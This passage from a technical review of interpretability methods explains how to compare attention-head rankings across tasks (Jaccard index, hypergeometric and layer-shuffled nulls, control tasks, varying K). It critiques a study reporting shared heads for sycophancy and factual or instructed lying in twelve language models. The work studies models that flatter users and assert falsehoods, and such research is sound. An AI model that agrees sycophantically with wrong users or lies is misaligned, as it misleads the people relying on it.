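so it carries the same information as the shared fraction on a less intuitive scale. Sets that share half their heads have a Jaccard index of 0.33, and an overlap of 13 out of 15 gives 0.76.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) used the Jaccard index to test whether instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, changes which heads matter. They compared three base models with their tuned versions on prompts in which a false statement contradicts a fact the model has learned, much like the iPhone prompts. They decided in advance to count an index above 0.6 (a shared fraction of 75%) as the same circuit and one below 0.3 (46%) as a new circuit. The top ten heads had an index of 0.67 to 0.82, so each pair of models shared eight or nine of them.

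The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. It uses every head, so it needs no K. If $r_h$ is the difference between head *h*'s ranks for the two behaviours and there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h r_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The weakness of the Spearman correlation is that it depends mostly on heads far below the top. Suppose that in a model with 208 heads, the heads ranked 1 to 15 for one behaviour are ranked 16 to 30 for the other, and vice versa, while the rest keep their places. The top-15 sets have no heads in common, but the correlation is above 0.99. If instead the top 15 are identical and in the same order, and the other 193 heads are in random order, the overlap is perfect but the correlation is only about 0.2.

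It is therefore best to report both a top-K measure and a correlation, as Pandere and colleagues did. Their correlations were 0.82 to 0.91, consistent with the overlap of the top ten. Neither measure includes the sign of a head's contribution, which is already missing from the ranking if the scores are unsigned.

### The calculation for Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of 8 heads, so N = 208. The square root of N is 14.4, which rounds up to K = 15. Two random sets of 15 heads would share 225/208 = 1.08 heads on average, so 13 shared heads are 12.0 times the number expected by chance.

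The probability of a result at least this large comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Fix the top 15 heads for sycophancy and draw 15 heads at random for lying. The probability of exactly *x* shared heads is

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{15}{x}\binom{193}{15-x}}{\binom{208}{15}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose *x* heads from sycophancy's 15 and the rest from the other 193. For 13 shared heads, this is 105 × 18,528 = 1,945,440. There are another 2,895 ways to share 14 heads and one way to share all 15. The total is 1,948,336 out of about 2.69 × 10²² possible sets, so the probability of sharing at least 13 heads by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

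The same calculation for smaller overlaps shows how quickly the probability falls:

| Shared heads out of 15 | Chance ratio | Jaccard index | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 0.30 | 0.00001 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, four shared heads would already be significant (p = 0.015). But these probabilities assume that every head in the model is equally likely to reach the top 15, which is unrealistic because heads differ both across and within layers. A tiny p-value shows that the two rankings are related in some way, which could be true of almost any two tasks in the same model.

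### Shuffling heads within layers

High-scoring heads tend to cluster in certain layers, as they did in the later layers of GPT-2 small on the iPhone prompts. If two behaviours rely on heads in the same few layers, their top-K sets will overlap more than random sets from the whole model, even if the behaviours use different heads within those layers.

Pandey checks for this with a layer-stratified permutation null. The test shuffles the labels of the heads within each layer, recounts the overlap, and repeats this 10,000 times. Each shuffle keeps the number of top heads that each behaviour has in each layer and randomises only which heads they are. If a layer has *H* heads, of which $a_\ell$ are in the first top-K set and $b_\ell$ in the second, the expected overlap is

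$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{H}$$

This can be far above K²/N. Suppose that in Gemma-2-2B both behaviours had five top heads in each of the same three layers. The expected overlap would be 3 × 25/8 = 9.4 heads instead of 1.08. An overlap of 13 would then have a probability of about 0.005, which is still low but far higher than 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The real sets can't be as tightly clustered as that, because Pandey reports a probability below 0.0001 for Gemma-2-2B, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can establish. The other seven models that Pandey tested this way also passed. Clustering by layer therefore doesn't fully explain the overlaps, but it may explain part of them, since the ratios printed beside these p-values, such as 12.0, use K²/N as the baseline. The average overlap across the shuffles would be a better baseline, and reporting it would take no extra work.

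### Heads that score highly on every task

Shuffling within layers still treats the heads in a layer as interchangeable. Some heads write much longer vectors than others in the same layer, or vectors that vary more from prompt to prompt. Under write-norm, both properties raise a head's score on any task. Variation raises it because lengths are never negative, so the noise doesn't cancel out.

Suppose 20 of Gemma-2-2B's heads are like this, and each task's top 15 are drawn at random from those 20. Two unrelated tasks would then share 225/20 = 11.25 heads on average. They would share 13 or more about 7% of the time, so the overlap that looked nearly impossible would be unremarkable. If the 20 heads were in 20 different layers, the within-layer shuffle wouldn't help either. With 13 shared heads, the expected overlap under the shuffle would be only 13/8, or about 1.6, so the result would still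 appear highly significant.

Large overlaps between unrelated tasks do occur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models, including two versions of Gemma-2-2B, on six tasks. These ranged from addition and Boolean logic to the indirect-object task and school science questions. They scored heads and MLPs together, using a refined form of attribution patching, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts.

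The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated another task's circuit. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating random components of the same types, which is a more common test. The circuits were important to the model but not specific to one task. With a second scoring method, the gap between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was larger, at 5.4 points.

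Most of this overlap came from MLPs, so the figure of 0.56 doesn't apply to rankings of heads alone. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLPs, and the top 10% of its components is 23 components, so two circuits made almost entirely of MLPs must overlap heavily.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and three of them were attention heads. One attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. Three shared heads wouldn't inflate a top-K overlap by much, but Li and Subramani counted only heads that appeared in all six circuits, and they chose each circuit's components from heads and MLPs together. A ranking of heads alone could contain many more shared heads. Running unrelated tasks through the same ranking procedure would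 show whether it does.

### Pandey's control tasks

Pandey ran control tasks on Gemma-2-2B. When a factual task required judging whether something was correct, the overlap was 13 of the 15 top-ranked heads, as high as between sycophancy and lying. Removing that judgement cut the overlap to 5. Unrelated tasks, such as classifying a text's sentiment or topic, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance, or roughly 4 to 7 shared heads in a model with 208 heads.

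Four to seven shared heads is a far more realistic baseline than the 1.08 expected from random heads. Even the control with 5 shared heads has a p-value of about 0.002 against random heads, so a study that reported only the p-value could have claimed a shared circuit for sycophancy and a task that involves no judgement of correctness. A significant overlap relative to random heads is therefore not evidence that two particular behaviours are linked.

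The overlap of 13 still stands out under the better comparison, but the evidence is weaker than its p-value suggests. One way to test this is to take a single top-15 set, say sycophancy's, and check which of its heads are also in the top 15 for each of the two factual controls. If 13 appear for the control with the judgement and 5 for the control without it, between 3 and 5 heads must appear for both. Only the heads that appear for exactly one control help distinguish the two, and they split 8 to 0, 9 to 1 or 10 to 2 in favour of the control with the judgement, depending on how many appear for both. If each of these heads were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability between 0.008 and 0.04. (This is McNemar's test. It treats the heads as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.) That is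 decent evidence that the judgement of correctness makes a difference, but the p-value is about fourteen orders of magnitude larger than 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The controls also help identify what the tasks share. If any factual task that requires judging correctness produces the same overlap, the shared heads are probably involved in judging correctness generally. That result would fit Pandey's claim that the model registers the error when it agrees with a wrong user, but it would not be evidence that these heads have a special role in sycophancy or deception.

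For instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to assert a wrong answer, the overlap on Gemma-2-2B was 6 out of 15. That is 5.5 times the overlap expected from random heads, with a probability of 0.0002, but it is within the range that unrelated tasks produced. The overlap in this model therefore does not support Pandey's inclusion of instructed lying in the shared circuit. It doesn't rule it out either, because heads that respond to the other differences between the two instructed-lying prompts may have displaced correctness heads from the top 15, so any evidence for including instructed lying has to come from interventions.

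Pandey ran a similar control on Llama-3.1-8B, using features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few out of 65,536 features. Pandey took the 100 features most associated with each task:

| Pair of tasks | Shared features out of 100 | Chance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and lying | 41 | 269 |
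| Lying and sentiment of film reviews | 32 | 210 |
| Sycophancy and sentiment of film reviews | 24 | 157 |

Two random sets of 100 would share 0.15 features on average, so even the lowest of these overlaps is far above chance. Pandey found that sycophancy overlapped significantly more with lying than with sentiment (p = 0.002, also from McNemar's test), and concluded, fairly, that the shared features serve evaluation in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness. However, the overlap between lying and sentiment is uncomfortably close to the one between lying and sycophancy, which a reader could not tell from "269 times chance" alone.

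Good control tasks change one thing at a time. For sycophancy and lying, one control could keep the question and the proposed answer but ask whether the answer is longer than five letters. Another could keep the words "Am I correct?" but apply them to something other than a fact. Where possible, the controls should use the same chat format, answer words and number of prompts as the main tasks, because fewer prompts make the scores noisier. Several controls are better than one, since a single control might share something with the target by chance. The reported result should be the difference between the target overlap and the control overlaps, with an error bar computed by resampling the prompts and repeating the ranking.

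### How reliable each ranking is

A low overlap can also mean that the rankings are noisy. To check this, the researcher splits the prompts for one task into two halves, ranks the heads on each half, and compares the two rankings. If the two top-15 lists for sycophancy share only ten heads, an overlap of nine between sycophancy and lying is close to the highest that such noisy rankings allow.

Pandey's split-half correlation of 0.87 on Qwen2.5-32B is between two rankings that each use half the prompts, so the full ranking should be more reliable. The standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the full ranking's reliability as 2 × 0.87/(1 + 0.87) = 0.93. This is also about the highest correlation to expect between two tasks that are each this reliable. Write-norms need the noise correction before the two halves are compared, or the correlation between them will be too high.

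A correlation over all heads can also make the top of a ranking look more stable than it is. Pandey repeated the scoring on NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google search questions. For both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, the head scores on the two datasets correlated at 0.99. In Gemma-2-2B, the top-15 sets from the two datasets were nearly identical, sharing all 15 heads for sycophancy and 14 for lying, so 13 shared heads between the two tasks is close to the most one could expect. In Llama-3.3-70B, only 61 of the top 72 heads matched for sycophancy and 57 for lying, so judging the overlap between tasks against a perfect 72 would understate how similar the tasks are.

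Changing the wording or difficulty of a task can shift the ranking much more than that. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for different variants of the same task had average Jaccard indices of only 0.30 to 0.66. These indices compare connections between components, which are far more numerous than the components themselves, so lower values are expected. Even so, an index of 0.5 would be high for some variants of one task in that study but below average for unrelated tasks in Li and Subramani's. The scoring method also matters. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the *same* task with an average index of 0.23, well below the 0.56 that one of the methods gave for different tasks. An overlap is informative only when compared with others measured with the same method, on the same kind of component and, ideally, in the same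 model.

The same caution applies to the results of Pandere and colleagues. A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so heads that score highly on everything probably still do after tuning. The overlaps they found would have a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ if heads were picked at random, but it would be more useful to compare them with the overlap on a task unrelated to conflicting facts. If that overlap were just as high, the result would show how little tuning changes heads in general.

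### Trying other values of K

Any single K is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers should repeat the comparison over a range of values. Pandey did this for ten of the twelve models, with K at 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50. The hypergeometric probability was below 0.00001 except at one small K on Qwen3-8B and one on Phi-4, where it was below 0.001. So the significance doesn't depend on the square-root rule. But the sweep uses the random-head null, so an overlap due to heads that score high on every task would also be significant.

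With small sets, K can matter a great deal. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 31B, includes a test of whether four heads singled out by ablation also rank highly on a text-copying score, among 192 heads in part of the model. The result depends on where the cut falls:

| K | How many of the four heads are in the top K | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.055 |
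| 30 | 3 | 0.012 |
| 31 | 4 | 0.0006 |
| 38 (chosen in advance) | 4 | 0.0013 |
| 45 | 4 | 0.0027 |

Someone who tried every K and reported only the best could claim a probability of 0.0006. To correct for this selection, one can shuffle the scores many times and pick the best K for each shuffle, just as for the real scores. Correcting for a choice among three values of K raised the probability in *Borrowed Geometry* from 0.0013 to 0.0037. The finding also survived correcting for a choice among three different scores, though the probability rose to 0.0133, about ten times its original value.

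Changing K can also reverse a comparison between models. When Pandere and colleagues presented the false statement as a short passage of invented evidence, Qwen's top ten heads were the same before and after tuning, while Gemma's had a Jaccard index of 0.67. With the top 20, Gemma's index was 0.90 and Qwen's was 0.82. The result at a single K is therefore not enough to conclude that one model's circuit changed more than the other's.

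The most informative sweep for two behaviours plots the shared fraction against K for the target pair and every control pair on the same axes. Every curve reaches 100% at K = N, where both sets contain every head. In Gemma-2-2B, two random sets of 50 heads share 24% of their members on average. If the target curve stays well above the controls over a wide range of K, the result doesn't depend on the exact choice of K. If it is well above them only around K = 15, the result might depend on two or three heads near the boundary, and the researcher should patch those heads individually before relying on them.

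## Overlaps found in language models

Researchers found heads that serve more than one task well before Pandey looked for them in sycophancy and lying. The best-known early example is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick showed that GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, also has the indirect-object circuit. They then looked for the circuit behind Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists several objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Li and Subramani report that the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads.

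Both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it, so they are more alike than they look. But GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of its answers right on the colour task. Merullo and colleagues treated this as a fault in the circuit. They adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the circuit would behave as it does on the indirect-object task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%.

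The repair is better evidence of a shared circuit than the 78% overlap in heads. If the heads have the same function in both tasks, a researcher who knows how they behave in one should be able to fix the model's performance on the other. The repair tested that prediction and could easily have failed, whereas counting shared heads doesn't test it.

Later studies found similar overlaps in other related tasks. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found a common sub-circuit for sequence-continuation tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found overlapping circuits for similar string-editing operations.

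### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani object that studies like these leave two explanations open. The shared components might carry out an algorithm common to both tasks, or the model might need them for everything it does. Their experiments on circuits of heads and MLPs supported the second explanation, because removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit.

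They also tested whether the components that two circuits do not share are specific to a task. They used stricter circuits, containing only components that ranked in the top 10% on every one of 1,000 prompts. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and those exclusive to one task, and ablated each group separately. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was again the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

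Li and Subramani found nearly the opposite with smaller units. When they built circuits from individual MLP neurons, circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons, or by 26.8 points more with a second scoring method. For whole components, the differences with the same two methods were 0.7 and 5.4 points.

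Neuron circuits change from prompt to prompt, which is a different weakness. The neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any single prompt. For heads and MLPs, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the method. Preliminary results for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were similar to those for neurons.

One likely reason for the difference is that a head or an MLP can carry many unrelated signals at once, so two tasks can use different signals in the same head without sharing a mechanism.

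A shared circuit can consist of general-purpose components. In the study by Merullo and colleagues, the shared heads probably serve many tasks that involve copying a word from the prompt. They still appear to perform the same function in both tasks, which is all that "shared circuit" means here. The general-purpose explanation casts doubt on the narrower claim that the overlap reveals a special link between two behaviours.

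### Different circuits for one task

A small overlap can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C again, and has to predict D. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed common and rare tokens in their natural proportions.

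The circuits came from ACDC, an automated method that starts with the full model and repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. Anyone who compared them by overlap would probably have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

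Further tests found no reliable sign of that. Connections that ACDC selected for only one band also helped on the other bands. A core of connections common to most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found the same pattern.

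This can happen when a model has two redundant routes, each able to perform the task. Removing either one has little effect, so the algorithm drops whichever scores lower on the prompts used. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests found differences in both function and structure.

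This problem affects Pandey's rankings less, because write-norm scores each head separately instead of selecting one from a set of duplicates. Patching scores are more vulnerable, since patching a single head may have little effect if that head has a backup. With either method, a difference between the top-ranked heads for two behaviours doesn't prove that the behaviours have separate mechanisms.

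The same study found that circuits score higher when a test keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections that ACDC chose. Accuracy differed by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit defined as a set of heads is always tested in the more generous way, because leaving a head on keeps all its connections.

### Grammar, arithmetic and word problems

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, compared three tasks in Gemma-9B that all involve telling correct inputs from incorrect ones. The inputs were pairs of sentences such as "Leslie isn't firing that actress" and "Leslie isn't firing that actresses", sums with correct and incorrect results, and short word problems with correct and incorrect answers.

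They searched for a set of heads instead of scoring heads one by one. They defined a task's circuit as the smallest set in which restoring any ten heads recovers at least a quarter of the performance lost when the whole set is removed. The search ablates five neighbouring layers at a time to find the layers that matter. It then draws random groups of heads from those layers and discards the groups that restore the least performance. Because the search is random, they ran it 20 times.

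"Performance" here means how well a linear classifier can separate correct texts from incorrect ones, not whether the model gives the right answer. Chowdhary and colleagues applied the classifier to the final-layer vector at the end of each text, reduced to at most five dimensions. A head belongs to the circuit if it helps keep information about correctness available in that vector, whether or not the model uses it in a reply.

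Grammar and arithmetic shared many heads of minor importance. Sums and word problems shared more of the heads that mattered consistently. The most important heads, which the study calls "super-heads", had minimal overlap between tasks, according to its abstract. (The list of contributions in the same paper refers to *shared* super-heads, so the wording is not entirely consistent.)

If a language model had a few heads that signalled "this is wrong" for every kind of error, those heads should have ranked highest in all three tasks. This result limits how general the signal that Pandey describes could be. It is still compatible with a signal for factual errors, because noticing a plural noun after "that" requires no knowledge of facts. The wrong sums also gave half or one and a half times the correct value, so a head could detect many of them by size alone.

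### Three modes of sycophancy

Sycophancy may come in several kinds. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguished agreement out of warmth, flattery to win approval, and agreement to avoid conflict. They wrote 948 situations that put a model under social pressure, and ran each on Gemma-2-9B with a neutral system prompt and with one for each kind of sycophancy. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8% of the time. A linear probe on the model's activations separated the kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

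The perfect separation isn't very surprising, because each mode had its own system prompt and the activations presumably carry traces of it. Without system prompts, when only the situation suggested a mode, the probe still reached 96.7% at layer 18. But the situations also differed in wording, so some of this result may reflect the text rather than a kind of sycophancy, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

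They ablated each of the 96 heads in six of the model's layers and measured how much the prediction for the next token changed. Ablating 26 of these heads disrupted the warm mode more than the other two modes. No head was selective for flattery or for avoiding conflict. These numbers fit the results section's description of a largely shared set of heads better than the abstract's description of "distinct attention circuitry". Even the most important heads for the warm mode, ablated together, accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect.

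It is also suspicious that all 26 belong to the warm mode. That mode might be easier to disturb, in which case many heads would look selective for warmth without doing anything specific to it. When Jain and colleagues removed each mode's characteristic directions from the residual stream at layer 22, the effect was five to eight times as large for the warm mode as for the others.

The 70 remaining heads are not evidence of a sycophancy circuit either. A head counts as non-selective if it matters equally to all three modes, which includes heads that matter to none of them and heads that matter to every kind of text. Running the same ablations on an ordinary factual task would help separate these cases.

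These studies measure different things, so their percentages can't go side by side with Pandey's:

| Study | Unit | Score or search | Tasks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLPs, or single neurons | Approximate patching effect, top 10% | Six, from addition to science questions | Circuits of the other tasks |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Connections between components | Pruning by patching effect | One copying task with common or rare words | Repeated runs, and tests on the other word bands |
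| Chowdhary and colleagues | Heads | Pruning by whether right and wrong stay separable | Grammar, sums, word problems | The other two tasks |
| Jain and colleagues | Heads in six layers | Change in the next-token prediction after ablation | Three modes of sycophancy | The other two modes |
| Pandey | Heads | Write-norm, top √N | Sycophancy, two kinds of lying, opinions | Random heads; unrelated tasks only in Gemma-2-2B |

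### Sycophancy and lying in twelve models

Pandey compared the top-K heads for sycophancy with those for factual lying in twelve models, and with those for instructed lying in a smaller group. The Spearman columns give the rank correlation over all heads. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Model | Heads | K | Shared: factual lying | Spearman | Shared: instructed lying | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
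| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 0.95 | 6 (40%) | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 0.88 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 (62%) | 0.94 | 7 (27%) | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 0.95 | 11 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) | 0.88 | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,024 | 32 | 23 (72%) | 0.97 | 20 (62%) | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 (74%) | 0.96 | 25 (74%) | 0.91 |
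| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 (67%) | 0.90 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 0.80 | 10 (25%) | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 (59%) | 0.85 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 (67%) | 0.97 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) | 0.95 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 (71%) | 0.96 | 26 (36%) | 0.87 |

These figures come from version 4 of the preprint. Several of the Spearman values differ from those in version 1, but the overlap counts are the same.

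For factual lying, the shared fraction ranges from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. The median excludes Llama-3.3-70B, a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. Two random sets would share about 7% of their heads in Gemma-2-2B and 1.4% in the 70B models. Within the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, the fraction does not fall steadily as the models grow.

Pandey ran the control tasks on heads only in Gemma-2-2B, the model with the highest overlap. Those controls are the best evidence in the study that the overlap is related to judging correctness. For the other models, the paper compares the heads only with random ones, drawn either from the whole model or from the same layers.

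Pandey compares the overlap for the unrelated tasks, which is 4 to 7 times chance, with an overlap of 12 to 25 times chance for tasks that involve correctness. But the ratio in Gemma-2-2B can't exceed 13.9, so the upper end of the second range must come from larger models. The two ranges are therefore on different scales, and unrelated tasks in a larger model might also give ratios well above 7.

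The overlap doesn't depend much on the source of the questions. With 200 question pairs from NaturalQuestions instead of TriviaQA, sycophancy and factual lying again shared 13 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.3-70B they shared 47 of 72, compared with 51 on TriviaQA. The overlap is therefore not a quirk of one trivia dataset, but the shared heads could still be responding to the general form of the task.

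Further training changed behaviour much more than it changed the overlap. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, the rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. In another pair, Mistral-7B and its descendant Zephyr-7B, sycophancy rose 3.6-fold while the Spearman correlation went from 0.846 to 0.848. (The first of these doesn't match the 0.95 in the main table, and may be left over from an earlier analysis.)

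Pandey infers that training hides the circuit without removing it. But the overlap would also stay the same if it had little to do with sycophantic behaviour, which is likely, because write-norm doesn't measure how the model replies. The two models in each pair also share their original training, so their heads should rank similarly on almost any task, as should those of the base and tuned models that Pandere and colleagues compared.

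In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two tasks shared 7 of the top 15 heads (47%) even before the model was trained to be an assistant. The 58% in the main table is based on the top 19 heads instead, so the difference is weak support for Pandey's view that alignment training strengthens the shared structure.

### Counting features instead of heads

The overlap is smaller when Pandey counts sparse-autoencoder features rather than heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks share 87% of their top heads, but only 24 of their top 100 features at layer 12 and 31 at layer 19. In Gemma-2-9B, they share 38 at layer 21 and 21 at layer 31, and in Llama-3.3-70B, 36 at layer 50. This resembles the contrast Li and Subramani found between components and neurons. However, feature rankings might also be less reliable than head rankings, which alone would lower the overlap.

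Chance ratios are misleading here too. The 38 shared features in Gemma-2-9B are 62 times the number expected by chance, and the 36 in Llama-3.3-70B are 236 times. Llama's ratio is higher despite its slightly smaller overlap because its autoencoder has about four times as many features, so random sets of 100 would share fewer.

### Instructed lying and opinions

In most models, instructed lying overlaps with sycophancy much less than factual lying does. Instructed lying and sycophancy share 25% to 74% of their top-ranked heads, and 40% or less in five of the seven models. Pandey writes that "the same head set emerges in all three" tasks. This fits the results for Qwen3-8B and Mixtral but is hard to reconcile with Phi-4, where 30 of the top 40 heads differ.

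The two measures of similarity disagree in Phi-4. Sycophancy shares more of its top 40 heads with factual lying (16) than with instructed lying (10), but its Spearman correlation is higher with instructed lying (0.89) than with factual lying (0.80). The correlation mostly reflects the 1,560 heads outside the top 40.

The control tasks showed that in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap with instructed lying is no higher than for unrelated tasks. The other models had no controls, so we can't tell whether 27% in Gemma-2-9B or 36% in Llama-3.3-70B is high or low. The top-ranked heads make up a smaller share of all heads in the larger models, so the baseline overlap could well be lower there than in Gemma-2-2B.

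Qwen3-8B has the highest overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying, and it may also be the clearest case of general-purpose heads. Its top 34 heads for sycophancy include 25 of the top 34 for factual lying and 25 of the top 34 for instructed lying. Pandey also tested opinion prompts, which have no correct answer. Of the 25 heads shared by sycophancy and factual lying, 23 were also in the top 34 for opinions.

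| Model | Shared by sycophancy and factual lying | Also in the top K for opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 29 |

The heads in the last column might deal with agreement in general, which both sycophancy and opinion prompts involve, or they might write long, variable vectors on any prompt. Pandey finds that the direction the model writes for opinions is nearly perpendicular to the one it writes for factual errors, and so sensibly claims only that the tasks use the same heads, not the same signal.

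In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, nine of the 13 shared heads drop out when opinions are added. This fits the control tasks and supports the idea that the sharing is specific to factual correctness. The evidence for a link between sycophancy and factual error is therefore fairly good in Gemma-2-2B and poor in Qwen3-8B, although the shared fractions alone (87% for Gemma and 74% for Qwen) would suggest a similar conclusion for both.

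### Ranking the heads by patching

Ranking heads by write-norm might produce overlaps that a causal score would not. Pandey checked this in three models by patching each head and ranking the heads by how much the logit difference changed, separately for sycophancy and for factual lying.

| Model | Prompt pairs | Shared heads by patching | Correlation between the two patching grids | Shared heads by write-norm |
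|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 0.78 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 0.93 | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 150 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.49 | 21 of 32 (66%) |

In the two small models, patching supports the write-norm result. Largely the same heads affect the answer in both tasks, even with only 30 pairs of prompts per task.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 of the 15 heads with the largest effects on sycophancy are also among the 15 with the largest effects on lying, though this is still about 13.7 times the number expected by chance. The different values of K account for little of the gap between this overlap and the one measured at K = 32, since random sets would share 1.5% of their heads at K = 15 and 3.1% at K = 32.

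Noise could be part of the reason. If many heads in Llama each have a small effect, their order near the top will be unstable even with 150 pairs. Redundancy could also scramble the order. Or write-norm may pick up heads that respond to wrong answers in both tasks, while different heads turn that response into "Yes" or "No" in one task and "True" or "False" in the other. That would fit Pandey's account of an error signal that later parts of the model override, but the two behaviours would then share the heads that detect errors, not the heads that most affect the reply.

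The agreement in the small models also needs a control. Pandey does not report patching overlaps for sentiment, topic or other unrelated tasks, so any two tasks that end in a choice between two words could typically share 10 or 11 heads in these models. Patching shows that a head affects the answer to each question, but a head that helps produce short answers of every kind would also affect both answers.

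## From shared heads to a shared circuit

A head can affect the answers in two tasks while computing something different in each. Its value and output matrices stay the same, but what it writes depends on which positions it attends to and what earlier layers have written there. So the 13 top-ranked heads that sycophancy and factual lying share in Gemma-2-2B are not enough to establish a shared circuit.

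### Overlap and faithfulness

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue that researchers who compare mechanisms should measure faithfulness instead of overlap. They tested two fast approximations to patching on tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had found by intervention. Both methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with the earlier ones, but one method's circuits performed the task worse on their own.

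A high overlap can still leave out heads that the circuit needs. Suppose someone found 22 of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and missed only the four S-Inhibition Heads. The overlap would be 85%, but the circuit would lack the signal that steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name.

Faithfulness can also be measured across tasks by keeping only one task's circuit and testing it on another task. For one pair of tasks, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the other's task, but the reverse test gave only 0.2. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it couldn't have predicted both results.

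Pandey cites this work but doesn't report a cross-task test of this kind. Such a test would ablate all but the top heads for lying and check whether the model still responds differently to users who are right and users who are wrong.

### Independent computations in the same heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) describes transformers in which independent computations share some heads. The models were trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, and they tracked each process in a separate, orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Some heads specialised in one process, some worked with other heads on a single process, and some contributed to several.

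This is possible because the task determines only the sum of the heads' contributions. Suppose the update for process 1 should take 60% of its information from the previous token and 40% from the current one, and the update for process 2 should take 20% and 80%. Two heads can do this in at least two ways. In the table, a head's gain is the factor by which its matrices multiply the information about a process. The rest of the head's attention goes to the current token.

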